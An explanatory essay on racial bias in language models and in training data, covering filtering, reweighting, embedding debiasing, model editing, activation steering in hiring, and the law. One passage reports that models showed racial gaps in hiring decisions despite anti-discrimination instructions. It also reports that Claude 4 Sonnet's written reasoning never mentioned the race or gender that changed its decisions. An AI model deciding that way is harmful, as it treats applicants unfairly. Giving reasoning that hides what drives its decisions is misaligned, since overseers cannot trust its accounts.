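When Google researchers built C4, a collection of web pages for training language models, they deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, whatever the context. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the collection with and without this filter. It had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of the deleted pages, only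 31 per cent belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine or law.

The 42 per cent is a rough figure, because it depends on the 2016 dialect model, which was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators read C4 documents that this model had labelled as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the documents that the model rated slightly more likely than not to be AAE, but in only 23.0 per cent of those it rated most likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The direction of the finding still holds, because a second classifier, which detects grammar such as the habitual "be", also showed that the word list had made every feature of AAE rarer. Newer filters use models instead of word lists, and 13 of the 16 that the study tested were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned text.

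Keeping all the texts would not clearly be better, because the word list did remove many that annotators considered stereotyping. Of the texts with AAE features that the list left in, the annotators thought 51 per cent were unlikely to come from a native speaker. They judged about a quarter to reinforce stereotypes, though they agreed with each other on this no more than expected by chance. If parodies of AAE contribute to covert prejudice, as Hofmann and colleagues suspect, a filter that removes real speakers' texts but leaves in imitations could make that prejudice worse.

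For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran 500 web sentences through four training-data filters and asked two linguistics students to judge the same sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken removals in a whole collection could be lower. The study covered gender and region of origin, not race. In its most extreme result, Meta's Llama-Guard rated as unsafe 95.9 per cent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter had flagged, against 26.2 per cent for other regions. A few similar web pages could have produced the high rate for Central Americans.

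Filters made for web pages also work badly on old books and newspapers. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried one that reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army". A word list would have been no better, because in one newspaper archive "bitch" always meant a female animal. They built their own classifier, Celadon, for a collection of out-of-copyright text, most of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They had the language model Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 on each of five scales, four for kinds of prejudice (including race and origin) and one for violence, then trained Celadon to reproduce the scores. Celadon works about 40 times as fast as Llama. How a passage is handled depends on its total score.

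| Total score, out of 15 | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no 3 on any one scale | Keep it unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Add a content warning written by a language model |
| 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite it |

These thresholds are lenient because old text is scarce and the researchers wanted to preserve its historical character. A passage whose only fault is that it openly promotes racial hatred scores 3 and stays in the collection with a warning.

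Celadon's accuracy on race was 95.1 per cent, but about 93 per cent of its training passages scored 0 for race, so a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well. On a measure that adjusts for how rare the higher scores are, Celadon reached 73.4 per cent. Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier but not a language model trained on the treated text, so it is unknown how much the treatment weakens a model's stereotypes. Unlike deletion, rewriting also creates a false record. A newspaper of 1850 rewritten to argue against a prejudice it promoted is useless to anyone who wants a historical model to write as people did then.

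### Changing the labels

If annotators misread a dialect, new labels from better-informed annotators can help, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggested. Relabelling works only where someone can recognise the right answer, which is impossible in the file of an offender whom the police never caught. In such cases, changing what the model predicts may help more, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of cost.

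Reweighting leaves the labels alone and changes how much each example counts. In a method that Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, every example gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label together)

and the training procedure multiplies the example's penalty by it. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 stories in the imagined newspaper archive mention Eastfield. Six in ten of those carry the crime label, against one in ten across the archive.

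| Stories | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastfield, crime | 300 | 0.17 | 50 |
| Eastfield, not crime | 200 | 2.25 | 450 |
| Elsewhere, crime | 700 | 1.36 | 950 |
| Elsewhere, not crime | 8,800 | 0.97 | 8,550 |

After weighting, one story in ten is about crime in both places, and the word "Eastfield" no longer predicts the label by itself. But weighting loses information, because 300 real crime stories now count as 50, and any quirk in the 200 ordinary Eastfield stories counts more than double. The method also assumes that the two rates should be equal, which was not true of illness in Obermeyer's hospital data.

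Kamiran and Calders also described the blunter option of flipping the labels of borderline cases until the groups' rates match. If the original labels were accurate, this deliberately adds errors to the data.

Retiring an outdated category takes less work, but it also achieves less. ImageNet's classifiers cannot return a slur that is no longer on the list. But if the label "blacks" in the *New York Times* classifier were renamed, the classifier would apply the new name to the same stories because it would have learned from the same examples. If the label were deleted, the classifier could still score a story about a school-board election in Eastfield too high for crime.

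### Subtracting a race direction

Later corrections work on the model's internal numbers. The oldest of these methods assumes that an embedding contains a direction that corresponds to race, and removes it. To find the direction, researchers take sets of parallel words, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", and work out along which line their embeddings differ most. If b is that direction, with length 1, and w is the embedding of a word that should be neutral, the corrected embedding is

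w′ = (w − (w·b)b) / |w − (w·b)b|

Here w·b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and it measures how far w points along b. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0). Then w·b is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6b from w leaves (0, 0.8). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to b. One direction may not be enough for several racial groups, so the method can subtract more than one.

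Bolukbasi and others introduced this technique for gender in 2016. In 2019, Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended it to race in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, using embeddings trained on 56 million sentences written by American Reddit users. They measured the average distance between racial terms and stereotyped words, where 1 means unrelated. Projection raised this average from 0.892 to 0.925, and a variant that only partly removes the direction raised it to 0.985. The corrected embeddings were slightly worse for labelling parts of speech and slightly better for recognising names. Unlike the WEAT score, this average does not compare groups, so it could rise even if stereotyped words stayed closer to one group than to another.

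Gonen and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated a deeper problem for gender in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Projection changes where "nurse" lies in relation to "he" and "she", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words and had a program sort them into two clusters with no information about gender. The clusters matched the gender associations of 99.9 per cent of the words before projection and 92.5 per cent afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words then predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

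So a résumé classifier built on the corrected embeddings could still learn the stereotype from a word's neighbours. Manzini and colleagues ran a similar check for race and found the same kind of clustering, although removing more directions from the embeddings weakened it.

### Editing a language model

A language model doesn't have one fixed embedding per word that can be corrected, so model editing changes the weights that compute each word's representation. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small additional networks to propose changes to a few of a model's last layers. The training penalty grew with the difference between the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. To protect the model's general command of language, the penalty also grew if the probability of a nonsense version of the sentence changed.

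The table gives the results for race on StereoSet, where 50 is neutral. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a nonsensical one.

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 61.6 | 56.3 | −5.1 |
| Gemma-2b | 64.2 | 55.9 | −4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.0 | 51.5 | −8.6 |
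| Llama3-8B | 65.0 | 53.5 | −11.8 |

Two projection methods left Llama3 at about 65, so editing clearly did more. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as small to none, which is hard to reconcile with the last column. After editing, Llama3 chose nonsense in about one in five comparisons, up from one in thirteen, and its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 70.0 to 65.2 per cent.

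The stereotype scores also call for some caution, because the editing networks calculated each change from the test sentences themselves. The results therefore mainly show that the method can correct sentences it has been given. The researchers report that the edits carried over to similar wording, but this does not establish whether the edits would change a hiring decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured racial gaps in models' hiring decisions. Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove these gaps. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions in every prompt, but the gaps returned when they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from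 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones.

Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they probably don't explain the direction of the gap. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help to spot the problem. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

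The researchers then edited the internal activations of four open models while they ran. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a word. As in projection, the method finds a direction u that separates text about Black people from text about white people. Instead of removing that direction, it moves every activation v to the midpoint m between the two groups' averages:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

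If the averages along u are 2 and 6, then m is 4, and every activation moves to 4 along u, whether it started at 1 or 7. Removing the direction, which would move them all to 0, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, probably because 0 was far from the values they normally compute. The method handles gender in the same way, using a second direction.

After this edit, the gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The directions came from artificial examples in which a name or a plain statement indicated the person's race, but the edit also worked when the only clue was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

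Karvonen and Marks tried to erase only the influence of the models' associations about race on the decision, not the associations themselves, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies less here. But editing activations requires access to a model's internals, which customers of the commercial systems do not have. The tests also compared only Black and white candidates, most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the models are now several generations old.

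### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An employer can also leave the model alone and change the threshold. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 jobs, and a model sorts them into three bands. The numbers in brackets show how many applicants would do the job well.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 (32) | 20 (16) |
| Medium | 40 (20) | 40 (20) |
| Low | 20 (4) | 40 (8) |

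With one threshold, the employer hires all 60 high scorers, 48 of whom do well. Group B's selection rate is half of group A's, far below four fifths. With separate thresholds, the employer could hire 30 people from each group, taking 10 of group B's 30 from the medium band. On average 45 of the 60 would do well, three fewer than with one threshold.

The estimate of that loss is only as reliable as the score. If past managers underrated group B, and its medium scorers are as good as the high scorers, then 8 of those 10 do well instead of 5. The total is 48 again, so there is no loss. An employer whose only evidence is the old managers' ratings cannot tell which case applies.

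Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race. Employers have more freedom to choose a different test for everyone before they use it. A court that set a separate COMPAS threshold for Black defendants would face constitutional limits on classifying people by race. Editing a model's activations may be easier to defend than setting separate thresholds, because it treats every applicant alike and does not require a record of anyone's race.

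### When a better score misleads

Several of these corrections count as successes because a stereotype score moved towards 50. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) shows why that can be a mistake. Kumar tested ten open models on 362 English items, 82 of them about race or ethnicity, and on machine translations into seven languages. Each item pairs a stereotyped continuation with its opposite, and a score of 0.5 means the model finds both equally likely. The models averaged 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in each of the other languages. An auditor could easily conclude that the models are fairer in Hindi or Swahili.

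Some of that drop is noise, because rewording the English also changes scores. But scores in Hindi, Korean and Swahili fell clearly further than rewording could explain. An item's score in English correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording and at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Translated items' scores were typically about as far from 0.5 as before. The models still had preferences, but different ones that happened to cancel out more in the average.

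A model that scores 0.9 on five items and 0.1 on five others averages 0.5, the same as a model that scores 0.5 on all ten, even though the first has strong associations for every group in the test. Xu and colleagues' share of stereotyped wins has the same weakness, since a model that strongly favours the stereotype half the time gets the ideal score of 50. Kumar can't tell whether the models have different associations in each language or the translations changed the items' meaning, and the models were small.

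Ordinary mistakes can be just as misleading. In one public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the sentence that goes against the stereotype, but it is easy to misread as marking the stereotypical one. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced labelling errors of this kind, the English average fell to 0.49 and every difference between languages seemed to vanish.

### Who checks, and who has to

Research on AI safety contributes little to this work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety research, 8 mentioned race, 6 of those only in passing, and none named Black communities. These numbers are low partly because the study classed social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, and partly because it covered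 only titles and abstracts. It also found 254 papers focused on race, nearly all framed as ethics, so the count shows a division of labour more than a total absence of research. The division still has consequences. Of the 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs, none made race a substantial topic. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish also set no threshold at which racial harm would oblige the company to act.

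The public register that Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose would make such testing routine. Independent auditors would run the same indirect tests on each model and publish the results, so that anyone could compare versions. Developers would give the auditors copies of models from successive stages of training, which would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. Lehr, one of Marin-Llobet's two co-authors, owns part of a company that works on removing bias from models, though the company did not fund the commentary. Kumar's results suggest that the register should not publish only averages, because a developer could then improve its entry by training a model until its preferences cancelled out. Publishing the result for each item, beside the change that rewording alone produces, would make this easier to detect.

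The law already imposes some duties, but Europe has delayed them and the United States is weakening them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and policing, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them, though it sets no numerical limit. An amendment now in force, described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. The same amendment makes it easier to check for bias, which usually requires knowing people's race. Organisations may process such sensitive data when "strictly necessary" for detecting and reducing bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) notes that this permission once covered only providers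 of high-risk systems but now also covers those who deploy them. US law has long recognised disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal if it harms one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that principle, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. However, Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue.
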